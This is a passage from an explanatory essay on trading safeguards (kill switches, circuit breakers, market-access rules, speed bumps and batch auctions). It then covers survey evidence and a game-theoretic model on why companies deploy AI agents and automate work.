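Stopping can also create new risk. Suppose a firm has bought an index fund in New York and is about to sell the matching future in Chicago. If the kill switch blocks the sale, the firm will lose money if the market falls. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Union's securities regulator, firms should have gradual procedures to limit disorder in the market. A single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset, immediately, but the firm does not need one button connected to every system.

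A circuit breaker halts or limits trading for everyone when prices move by a set amount. The main American versions since 2013 compare with a kill switch as follows:

| | Kill switch | Price band for one stock | Market-wide circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A person's decision or a firm's own limit | The stock's price moves too far from its recent average | The S&P 500 falls too far from the previous close |
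| **Who stops** | One firm, or part of it | Everyone trading that stock | Everyone trading stocks |
| **What rivals can do** | Keep trading | Trade other stocks | Wait |
| **When trading resumes** | When someone restores access | Normally after five minutes | After 15 minutes, or the next day |

### Making every firm carry the controls

In 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. This "naked access" made up an estimated 38 percent of daily stock trading, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Customers liked it partly for its speed, since even a very quick check could make a trader lose a race for a stale quote.

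A faulty program could trade for minutes before the broker noticed. In the SEC's example, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Suppose two brokers each earn 6 when both check orders. If one drops its checks, it attracts the fastest traders and earns 8, while the other earns 3. If both drop their checks, they share the customers again but face the risk of a runaway program, and each earns 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule requiring both brokers to check orders raises each one's profit from 4 to 6.

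The SEC made much the same argument. Some brokers had so far refused to offer naked access because it was too risky, even though it accounted for more than a third of the market. The SEC warned that competition could force them to offer it unless a rule prohibited it.

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) ended the practice. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks, so it cannot leave them to the customer whose program they are meant to restrain. It must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

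The SEC estimated that setting up the technology would cost the average broker about $51,000, since most already had many of the controls. Some brokers and other commenters gave figures from $500,000 a year to more than $2 million for building a system. The SEC accepted that the checks would slow orders and might limit algorithmic trading by some small firms, but it thought the reduction in risk justified the expense and these drawbacks.

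The rule had been in force for over a year when Knight failed. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. In its internal reviews, Knight had never considered whether the order-sending program might malfunction. Even when a rule stops brokers from competing by removing controls, a firm can still fail to notice that one is missing.

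The American rule requires brokers to block bad orders but does not explicitly require a kill switch for orders already in the book. The EU has explicitly required one since January 2018, through Article 12 of RTS 6, a technical standard under its main financial markets law, MiFID II. The article, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which program and which trader, desk or client sent each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping the rest. *Resilience of Trading Systems* shows that Britain kept the same wording after leaving the EU. Article 12 covers only cancellation, and other parts of RTS 6 require checks that block new orders.

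American exchanges began offering their own kill switches after Knight's failure, and EU rules require trading venues to have them. An exchange can cancel a firm's orders even when the firm's systems have stopped responding. But each switch works only on the exchange that runs it, so a firm that trades on a dozen exchanges still needs its own way to stop trading on all of them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has recently found more problems with how firms manage their controls than with whether they have them. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade for their own accounts. All ten had adequate checks before orders left the firm, but some had unclear ownership of those checks, outdated policies or unsophisticated testing. Some did not record who was allowed to run each program, and some had a limited understanding of how outside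 suppliers had built the programs they used. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances, to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The FCA published no finding on how quickly the ten firms could use their kill switches. Speed matters because Knight had people watching the position grow and still took 45 minutes to stop it. In the EU, national regulators had been applying the rules differently, so ESMA issued guidance in February 2026 to make supervision more consistent. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) covers checks before trading, governance, testing and programs from outside suppliers, and is based partly on a joint exercise by national regulators in 2024.

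### Stopping everyone at once

American exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since October 1988. The first version stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12 percent at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400. As with Rule 80A, the thresholds were set in points, so they became stricter as stock prices rose. Exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. On October 27, 1997, the Dow hit both levels and trading ended early, although the total fall was only about 7 percent.

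Exchanges switched to percentage thresholds for circuit breakers in 1998, with the first at 10 percent. The Dow's 9.16 percent drop in the flash crash was too small to trigger it. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. Since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. has stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day.

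Regulators also added breakers for individual stocks soon after the flash crash. In the first version, a 10 percent move within five minutes stopped trading in that stock everywhere for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. But bad trades could still happen before the pause. Price bands, introduced in 2013, prevent trades outside a range around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock averaging $100, the usual range is $95 to $105. If sellers are offering at $95 and find no buyers after 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

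These pauses do not always calm the market. On Nasdaq, the first single-stock pauses interrupted sharp price trends and helped prices adjust to a new level, but spreads and volatility increased afterwards. On August 24, 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Market makers in an index fund need current prices for the stocks it holds, so pauses in some securities made others harder to price. Pausing a stock protects its investors from an absurd price, but it can also lead market makers to stop quoting other securities.

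An approaching halt may also speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has borrowed money to buy stocks, the market is down 6 percent, and trading will stop at 7 percent. If trading stops before the fund sells, it will have no way to raise cash if its lender demands it. The fund therefore sells now, and if enough others do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

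The best-known example is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. On January 4, the breaker's first day, the index hit the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7 it did so about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market traded for only about 14 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

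The speed of the second fall on both days fits the magnet effect. The thresholds were close together, and anyone who did not sell before prices reached the second one would have to hold until the next day. But investors also had other reasons to sell, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Two days of trading are too few to tell how far prices would have fallen without the breaker.

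The American breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 percent threshold, though it came close on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The wider gap between thresholds probably helped, since a trader returning after the 7 percent halt was still some way from the next one. But the index closed below the first threshold on three of the four days, and nobody can observe the same days without a breaker. The evidence for a calming effect is therefore modest, and China's two days are similarly weak evidence that breakers in general make selling worse.

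### Why neither kind of stop leads to withdrawal

A firm that pauses alone on an ordinary day loses trades to its rivals, but a market-wide halt removes that penalty because nobody can trade. The firm can use the time to check its data or repair a program. When trading resumes, a firm that keeps its program off faces the same rivals as before, and a fifteen-minute halt is too short to hire and train people to quote by hand instead.

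A trading halt is also too short to test whether firms would be better off without the software. Their profits during a halt mainly reflect what they lose by not trading at all. To learn whether automation has trapped them, firms would have to keep trading for weeks or months with none of them using these programs.

Mandatory controls, such as those required by the Market Access Rule, stop a rival from gaining by leaving out a safety check, so a careful broker can keep its checks without losing customers to a careless one. The rule also benefits a market maker that wants to run its program more safely. But it gives almost no help to a market maker that wants to replace its program with people, because a rival that follows every rule can still quote faster than a person.

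On March 23, 2020, five days after the last halt, the NYSE closed its trading floor to protect people from COVID-19. The exchange's computers kept matching orders, and its market makers went on trading from elsewhere. People began returning to the floor in late May.

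## Slowing every trader at once: speed bumps, batch auctions and message fees since 2012

A trading halt stops everyone for minutes, and then the firms resume racing each other. Some exchanges have instead tried slowing trading by a few thousandths of a second all day. If nobody can profit from being a microsecond ahead, a firm can stop paying for faster equipment without falling behind firms that still have it.

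A speed bump is a short delay that a trading venue adds to some or all incoming orders. A message fee is what a firm pays for the orders and cancellations it sends. Like the batch auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed, both measures leave the trading programs running and are meant only to reduce the reward for speed.

### A microsecond's lead under each kind of delay

The market maker described earlier is offering 100 shares at $20.02 when news moves the stock's value from $20.01 to $20.10. The market maker's cancellation takes 20 microseconds to reach the exchange, and the fastest sniper's order takes 19. In a continuous market, which handles messages as they arrive, the sniper gets the shares and makes $8.

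A fixed delay on every message does not change who wins. If the exchange adds 350 microseconds to each message, the sniper's order arrives after 369 microseconds and the cancellation after 370, so the sniper still wins.

If the exchange delays only orders that trade against existing quotes, the cancellation arrives after 20 microseconds and the sniper's order after 369. The market maker would be safe even if its cancellation took 300 microseconds, so it can give up its fastest link. It still can't rely on a person to cancel, because someone who needs two seconds to do so would need a delay nearly 6,000 times as long. Snipers still have some reason to be fast, because they race each other for any quote its owner fails to cancel.

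A random delay makes the race close to a coin toss. If each message waits between one and three milliseconds, with every delay equally likely, the sniper's lead lets it arrive first only 50.05 percent of the time. But a firm might improve its odds by sending several copies of the same order.

A message fee makes competing more expensive without changing the order in which messages arrive. Canada introduced one in 2012. If four snipers have an equal chance at the $8, each expects to make $2, and a fee of 50 cents per order takes a quarter of that. A flat fee also falls on market makers, who constantly cancel and replace quotes without trading, so it could widen spreads.

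Brolley and Zoican propose a narrower fee that charges only fast firms that take quotes, and only during bursts of heavy traffic. In their analysis, the fee reduces sniping and earns an exchange more than renting out space next to its computers, according to a research review by Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* Nobody has yet measured the fee's effects in a real market.

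### The same lead in a batch auction

Now suppose the exchange holds an auction every 1,000 microseconds. It keeps orders secret until the interval ends and then finds the price at which supply meets demand. Arriving earlier within the interval gives an order no priority. What matters is when the news breaks:

| News breaks after | Sniper's order | Market maker's cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
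| 0 to 980 microseconds | In time | In time | The old quote is gone before the auction |
| 980 to 981 | In time | Too late | The sniper makes $8 |
| 981 to 1,000 | Too late | Too late | Both messages go into the next auction |

The lead therefore matters one time in a thousand, so it is worth an average of 0.8 cents per piece of news, compared with $8 in the continuous market. Even when the market maker misses the deadline, it loses less if several snipers meet it, because they have to outbid each other and push the auction price toward $20.10.

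Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, give the condition under which no firm buys speed in order to snipe:

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} \cdot \lambda_{\text{jump}} \cdot E(J) < c$$

Here $\delta$ is the time advantage that a firm can buy and $\tau$ is the length of a batch. The other symbols still stand for the frequency and size of price moves and the cost of speed. The condition uses the whole move because competition in this model has already pushed the spread to zero. With a nine-cent move every minute and quotes of 100 shares, each microsecond of advantage earns a firm 0.9 cents a minute. If speed costs $2 a minute, as in the earlier race example, a firm would profit from buying it only if it gained more than about 220 microseconds.

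In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2020) suggest that batches of half a millisecond to a millisecond would probably be long enough, and some people in the industry told them 50 microseconds might be. With 50-microsecond batches, a one-microsecond lead would decide one race in 50.

### Laboratory tests

Firms keep their budgets for speed secret, so it is hard to tell in real markets whether they are spending less on it. Researchers have therefore built small markets where they can watch people buy speed.

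Aldrich and López Vargas put paid participants into 24 markets of six traders each. Participants chose whether to be market makers or snipers and could change their minds at any time, while software carried out their strategy. For a fee, they could cut their reaction time from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. Half the markets traded continuously and half held an auction every three seconds. The experiment also varied how often the asset's value changed and how often investors arrived:

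| | Calm: continuous | Calm: batch | Volatile, few investors: continuous | Volatile, few investors: batch | Volatile, many investors: continuous | Volatile, many investors: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traders paying for speed** | 56% | 20% | 69% | 32% | 69% | 21% |
| **Average best spread** | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| **Profit per trader per period** | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 4.31 | 1.52 |

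Spreads and profits are in the experiment's own currency. The asset started at 100 in that currency, and the software allowed no spread below 0.1. Speed cost about the same in the first two versions and twice as much in the third.

Batch auctions cut spending on speed by more than half, but the model had predicted that this spending would disappear. One reason may be that the fast traders' time advantage was large compared with the length of a batch. In the calm version, a lone fast sniper could expect to earn about 0.013 a second by racing slow market makers, and speed cost 0.01. A programming mistake also left some time priority within each batch, which gave participants another reason to pay for speed.

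In both volatile versions, the traders earned less under batch auctions even though they spent less on speed, because they competed harder on price and investors got the savings. Firms in a wasteful speed race can therefore have no reason to ask for a joint slowdown, even if it would end the race.

Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested speed bumps on 56 students at the University of Toronto. Participants played 32 rounds, mostly in groups of three. In each round they could win 100 coins by reaching a stale quote before the other participants and before a computerized market maker cancelled it. They first received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on faster orders. Without a speed bump, they spent 75 percent. The table shows what they spent with one:

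| | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants and market maker delayed** | 75% | 71% |
| **Only participants delayed** | 60% | 59% |

The one-sided delay reduced spending on speed by about a fifth, while the delay on everyone had no significant effect. Lengthening the one-sided delay by two seconds cut spending by roughly another 8 percent, in a game where an unimproved order took five seconds on average. Most of the spending remained even then, because participants were still racing each other.

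In Khapko and Zoican's model, traders spend more on speed when a speed bump delays everyone by a random amount. Extra speed becomes more valuable to a trader when rivals draw longer delays and less valuable when they draw shorter ones, and the gain outweighs the loss. The students did not behave as the model predicts.

The economist Jun Aoyagi explained a different mechanism in Benefits Canada's *Are speed bumps in financial markets accomplishing their goals?* A speed bump that protects market makers lets them narrow their spreads, which makes each successful snipe more profitable. In the example above, if the spread falls from two cents to one, a nine-cent move earns the sniper 8.5 cents a share instead of 8. Snipers may then pay more for speed, even though investors benefit from the narrower spread. It is unknown whether real firms have done this, because data on their spending is lacking.

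### Speed bumps in real markets

Trading venues have tried several versions:

| Venue | Start | What it delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IEX (American stocks)** | 2013, as an exchange from 2016 | All orders, but IEX reprices some waiting orders immediately | 350 microseconds |
| **Aequitas NEO (Canadian stocks)** | March 2015 | Orders that take quotes | 3 to 9 milliseconds |
| **TSX Alpha (Canadian stocks)** | September 2015 | All orders except large ones that wait in the book | 1 to 3 milliseconds, random |
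| **Thomson Reuters (currencies)** | June 2016 | Everything except cancellations | 0 to 3 milliseconds |
| **Eurex (stock options)** | June 2019 | Orders that take quotes | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

IEX has the best-known speed bump. It sends every order through a coil of fiber-optic cable. This delay would protect nobody by itself, but IEX exempts its own updates to pegged orders, whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices move, IEX's computers update the pegged orders at once, while the sniper's order is still in the coil. Khapko and Zoican class this as a delay on everyone, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that in practice it is one-sided. Ordinary displayed quotes had no such protection when Budish, Lee and Shim examined IEX, and these quotes made up only 13 percent of its trading in the first half of 2020.

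One study that Aramian and Comerton-Forde review found that IEX's speed bump narrowed spreads across the whole American market. IEX had only about 2 percent of that market, so its delay is unlikely to have done this alone.

TSX Alpha's speed bump may have hurt some investors by protecting faster firms from them. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 2,000 shares, and Alpha and another exchange each show 1,000 for sale. The fund's order fills at once on the other exchange but waits a few milliseconds on Alpha. During that delay, a fast market maker can see the first trade and cancel its offer on Alpha before the fund can buy there.

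One study found that trading conditions in Canada worsened after Alpha introduced its delay, and attributed the decline to this kind of cancellation. A second found a neutral or slightly positive effect. Neither could isolate the speed bump's effect, because Alpha changed its fees and introduced a minimum order size at the same time. The Canadian regulator's 2018 report had the same problem, according to the consultancy Greenwich Associates.

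The evidence from Eurex is better. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) compared French stock options with a control group before and after the speed bump, and found that trading conditions on Eurex improved significantly. France's market regulator found narrower spreads and more contracts on offer on both Eurex and Euronext, a rival with no speed bump. Snipers may have become less aggressive on both exchanges, or something else may have helped both. For options that traded only on Eurex, the quoted spread narrowed but the spread investors paid did not.

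The betting exchange Betfair offers a longer record, having delayed bets for more than a decade before the paper was written. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that spreads narrowed and customers placed more bets when Betfair lengthened the delay. But those customers did not have dozens of competing venues for the same bet, so the delay was less likely to drive them away.

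Aquis, a European stock exchange, imposed a stricter rule than a delay in February 2016, when it banned firms trading for themselves from taking quotes. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study that found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11 percent and the number of shares on offer at Europe's best prices doubled, with no harm to other exchanges. But customers could still compare Aquis with exchanges that had no such ban, and Aquis lifted it in 2023. It said that without the fast firms' orders, liquidity had eventually fallen and trades took longer to complete. Its chief executive said customers now cared more about quick execution than about snipers.

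Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. The change is hard to use as a test of the two designs because it happened during the pandemic's market crash, when spreads were changing everywhere.

Rain gives a cleaner comparison than any of these reforms because its timing is unrelated to other market changes, such as new fees. As mentioned earlier, Shkilko and Sokolov found that trading gets cheaper when rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York. Only a few firms had those links, so the rain acted like a one-sided speed bump. Their finding shows what happens to spreads during a storm, but not whether firms would stop buying fast links if the slowdown were permanent.

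### Why exchanges rarely slow trading down

In June 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, asked whether the search for speed had "passed the point of diminishing returns". She was wary of imposing a solution and preferred to let exchanges compete to provide one. Six years later, all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously.

Budish, Lee and Shim attribute this to how exchanges make money. Investors can easily send an order to whichever exchange has the best price, so exchanges have to keep trading fees very low. The three largest exchange groups charged each side of a trade about a hundredth of a cent per share. At that rate, all regular-hours trading on American exchanges would bring in about $200 million a year.

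Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that exchanges made about five times as much from selling speed as from trading fees in 2018. A firm that wants to snipe stale quotes on one exchange needs that exchange's fastest data feed and a place for its computers in that exchange's building. A competitor's feed and space are no substitute, so exchanges have little reason to undercut each other.

In their model, if only one exchange switched to batch auctions, it would attract all the trading. Market makers there would no longer have to cover losses to snipers, so they would quote better prices, and investors would follow. The exchange could then charge a trading fee, as long as it was smaller than the saving. But if other exchanges copied it, competition would push the fee back to zero, and no exchange could sell speed any more.

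Suppose each exchange earns 3 a year from speed, and the first to switch would earn 8 a year until its rivals copied it and nothing afterwards. If none switches, each earns 30 over ten years. The first to switch would earn more than that only if its rivals took more than three years and nine months to copy it, and a rival losing all its business would surely respond sooner.

In the model, adoption is therefore a repeated prisoner's dilemma among exchanges. Each could gain for a while by switching, but all prefer that none does, and the fear of being copied is enough to hold them back. Trading firms also face a prisoner's dilemma, but they end up with too much speed because they cannot restrain each other. The exchanges' restraint keeps that race going. The 2024 version of the paper concludes that income from speed can sustain an inefficient market design indefinitely.

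The American proposal that best fits the theory came from the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had 0.5 percent of the market and so stood to lose little income from selling speed. It asked to impose a 350-microsecond delay on orders that take displayed quotes. It withdrew the proposal after the owner of the New York Stock Exchange bought the Chicago exchange.

Exchanges have other reasons to hesitate. Aramian and Comerton-Forde mention the cost of new technology, closer attention from regulators and the risk of losing high-frequency firms, which supply much of an exchange's volume. Experience also gives some reason to doubt that a slower exchange would win most of the market. European exchanges that run periodic auctions have won only a small share of trading, although their auctions differ from those economists recommend. IEX has grown more steadily, and by the third quarter of 2026 it handled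 about 8.5 percent of trading on American stock exchanges, according to OCC (2026), which settles trades in American options.

If the model is right, regulators could change the outcome without ordering every exchange to switch. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest subsidizing a new exchange or temporarily protecting the first one to adopt the design from imitators, as the United States does for some drugs. Their case relies partly on the order-protection rule, which stops other exchanges from trading at a worse price than a newcomer displays. The SEC has proposed abolishing that rule, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Without it, a small exchange with better prices would probably find it harder to attract orders.

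### The case for continuous trading

Critics of these designs can argue that trading has already become cheap. Investors can trade large American stocks at any moment, at spreads of about a cent. By one estimate, ending races would save about 17 percent of the spread, but that figure comes from a model, and the field studies above have not confirmed that the whole market would benefit.

Continuous trading also did well in older experiments. Aldrich and López Vargas cite one from 1982 in which continuous markets found the right price faster than periodic auctions and let buyers and sellers realize more of the possible gains from trade. Later studies mostly found the two about equal. But none of these experiments included traders who could buy speed, so they are weak evidence about markets where traders compete on speed.

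A delay on one exchange can also shift trading costs to another. In a model that Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe, fast traders leave the delayed exchange for one without a delay. Spreads then narrow on the delayed exchange and widen on the other. If several exchanges adopted different delays, brokers would have to work out how to split an order among them, and investors might get worse prices. Aramian and Comerton-Forde don't think regulators need to force exchanges to slow down, and they advise judging each proposal by its effect on the whole market.

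The most contentious objection is about fairness. A delay that applies only to orders that take quotes benefits market makers, many of which are large high-frequency firms. The Alpha example shows how such a firm could use the extra time to back out of a trade with an ordinary investor. Supporters answer that market makers compete and will pass their savings on. They did so in the laboratory, but researchers have observed this fairly clearly in actual markets only on Eurex, and only where Eurex had a competitor.

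### Regulators and the IEX options market

The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in June 2016. It also ruled that an exchange could delay orders by up to a millisecond and still count as "immediate", so other exchanges had to respect IEX's quotes. Without that ruling, they could have ignored those quotes, as they had been free to ignore manual quotes since 2007.

The SEC has been less receptive to exchanges that openly delay only one side. Greenwich Associates believes the Chicago Stock Exchange failed to get approval mainly because its quotes would have had the same protection while it treated one group of traders worse. Cboe's EDGA exchange gave up that protection when it proposed a four-millisecond delay for orders that take quotes. The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020, partly because EDGA had not justified the length of the delay or shown that it was "appropriately tailored"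 to stop sniping.

IEX then took its design to options. An options market maker quotes many contracts on the same stock, and when the stock moves, all those quotes can become stale together. It can usually cancel only one at a time, though some exchanges already offer a separate line for cancelling quotes in bulk. IEX Options adds the 350-microsecond delay, and its software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of step and quickly updates market makers' quotes. A market maker there can rely on the exchange's speed and buy less of its own.

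The SEC approved IEX's options market on September 18, 2025. Citadel Securities, a market maker, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision. Citadel handles about 30 percent of options volume, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026). At the hearing in April 2026, its lawyer said the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel also disputed that sniping was a problem in options and argued that IEX's quotes should not have protected status.

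On May 29, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected all five of Citadel's arguments. The court accepted the SEC's findings that sniping occurs in options and that IEX's design targets it accurately. It also upheld the SEC's conclusion that the design does not discriminate unfairly. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026) reprinted part of the opinion. Another appeals court had earlier upheld the SEC's approval of IEX's technology for stocks.

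IEX Options opened on October 2, 2026. It competes with 19 other American options exchanges, so a firm that dislikes the delay can send its orders to one of those instead.

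## Why companies deploy AI agents when their rivals do

A market maker needs software because a person cannot cancel a stale quote in time. Few other businesses have that problem, yet many now give work to AI agents, which are automated agents built on a general-purpose AI model that can do many kinds of task. A common explanation is that companies deploy them because their rivals do. Adoption figures alone cannot confirm this, because most surveys record whether a company uses AI, but not why or what the AI may do unsupervised.

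### How many companies use AI agents

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share that had was 24.6 percent for the period ending October 4, 2026, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is slightly more than businesses had predicted. Between December and May, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

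Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and found AI use rates of 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent among firms with fewer than 50.

Other counts are much higher because they measure something else. Ramp, a company that helps businesses manage their spending, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the data cover only Ramp's customers, and that a payment does not show that anyone used the product.

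The best source on agents in particular is a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. It separates companies that are experimenting with or piloting agents from those that are scaling them, which means they have moved past trials. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share stayed at 22 percent among smaller organizations. The numbers are lower within any one line of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12 percent for IT, 10 percent for software engineering and 3 percent for manufacturing.

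Even these companies may not be using agents that act without human approval. An agent that drafts a refund for a clerk to approve and an agent that pays the refund itself would both count as scaled.

Census Bureau researchers Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how much work companies hand over to AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, they analyzed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26, when 18 percent of firms used AI. Of those users, 66 percent said AI only helped workers with their tasks, so at most about a third of users, or 6 percent of all firms, had replaced any task with AI. Of the firms that had, 71 percent had replaced only a small number of tasks, so at most about 2 percent of all firms had replaced more than that. These shares are rough and probably out of date, because only about a tenth of the businesses contacted replied and AI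 use has grown by a third since then. They still suggest that companies using AI far outnumber those that would face a hard choice about withdrawing an agent.

### Evidence of pressure from rivals

Direct evidence that companies deploy AI because of their rivals is thin. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that earlier research has shown that competitive pressure speeds up adoption, and cite *Forced to Change?* by Li, Huang and Shi (2025). Elsewhere in their own paper, however, they say that study found that firms under scrutiny over labor issues invest in AI automation. Such scrutiny is a different kind of pressure from a competitor's use of AI.

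The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would conclude the same within a year. His claim is about what the technology can do, so a company that agreed with him would cut jobs even if no competitor had.

Asking executives for their motives would help, but their answers need careful interpretation. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what businesses expected from AI with what happened later and, according to TechInformed, found that early adopters' stated reasons for using it did not consistently match outcomes in their industries.

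Companies' own accounts of their results are more informative. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. If AI did so little for the firms that used it, competitors without it are unlikely to have fallen far behind. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. Agents have improved quickly since the survey, so that forecast may prove too low.

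By the summer of 2026, 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that more commercially successful firms use AI more broadly, although the causation could run either way, since successful firms have more money to try new tools.

The gap between large and small organizations is also hard to explain if competitive pressure is strong. If large companies' agents were quickly winning customers from smaller competitors, more of the smaller companies should have started scaling agents too, but the share doing so did not change in a year. They may lack the staff, or they may compete mainly with each other.

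A better test would need an event that forced some companies in an industry to stop using agents while their competitors continued, such as a supplier cutting off one company but not its rivals.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, examines whether companies could be trapped by the effect of layoffs on customers' spending. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps everything it saves on wages. But the workers it lays off then spend less, and its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

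Suppose five identical firms make up an industry, and each pays its workers a wage of $w = 1$ per task. AI does the same task for $c = 0.3$, so automating it saves $s = w - c = 0.7$. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff removes $\ell = 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ from the industry's sales. The five firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses 0.07 in sales and its four competitors lose 0.28 between them.

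Some tasks are easier to automate than others, and firms start with the easiest. The model sets the cost of integrating one more task at $k$ times the share already automated, with $k = 1$ here. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, firm $i$'s profit per task changes by

$$s\,\alpha_i - \frac{k\,\alpha_i^2}{2} - \frac{\ell}{N}\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \cdots + \alpha_N\right)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of its tasks that the firm automates and $N$ is the number of firms. The last term is the firm's share of the sales lost to layoffs at all the firms, including its own. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the next task costs as much to integrate as it would save, after allowing for the firm's own share of the lost sales. Firms acting together would count all the lost sales:

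$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} = 0.7 - 0.07 = 63\%$$

$$\alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k} = 0.7 - 0.35 = 35\%$$

The table shows one firm's change in profit as a percentage of its original wage bill:

| | Rivals automate nothing | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates nothing** | 0 | −9.8 | −17.6 |
| **Firm automates 35%** | +15.9 | +6.1 | −1.7 |
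| **Firm automates 63%** | +19.8 | +10.0 | +2.2 |

If every firm stopped at 35 percent, each would gain 6.1. But the bottom row has the highest gain in every column, so all five firms automate 63 percent and gain only 2.2. Workers' total income falls by 44 percent, compared with about 25 percent if the firms had stopped at 35 percent.

The paper concludes that "no firm can afford to be the one that holds back." In the table, automating 63 percent of tasks instead of none is worth 19.8 to the firm in all three columns. This supports the conclusion, but it also shows that rivals are not the reason to automate. As in any prisoner's dilemma, rivals that automate make the firm poorer but don't change its best choice.

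The more competitors a firm has, the less of the lost demand falls on the firm itself. In the model, a monopolist would automate 35 percent, each of two firms 52.5 percent, and each of a very large number almost 70 percent. Excess automation is therefore greatest in industries with many small firms.

In the example, the five firms earn more by automating 63 percent of their tasks than by automating none. Automating nothing is best for them jointly only if AI saves no more per task than the industry loses in sales, or $s \le \ell$. With these numbers, AI would have to cost at least 65 percent of the wage. If it cost 80 percent, firms deciding separately would still each automate 13 percent of their tasks, and all five would end up worse off than if none had. Cheaper AI weakens the case for automating nothing, but in the main example firms deciding separately still automate 28 percentage points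 more of their tasks than they would jointly.

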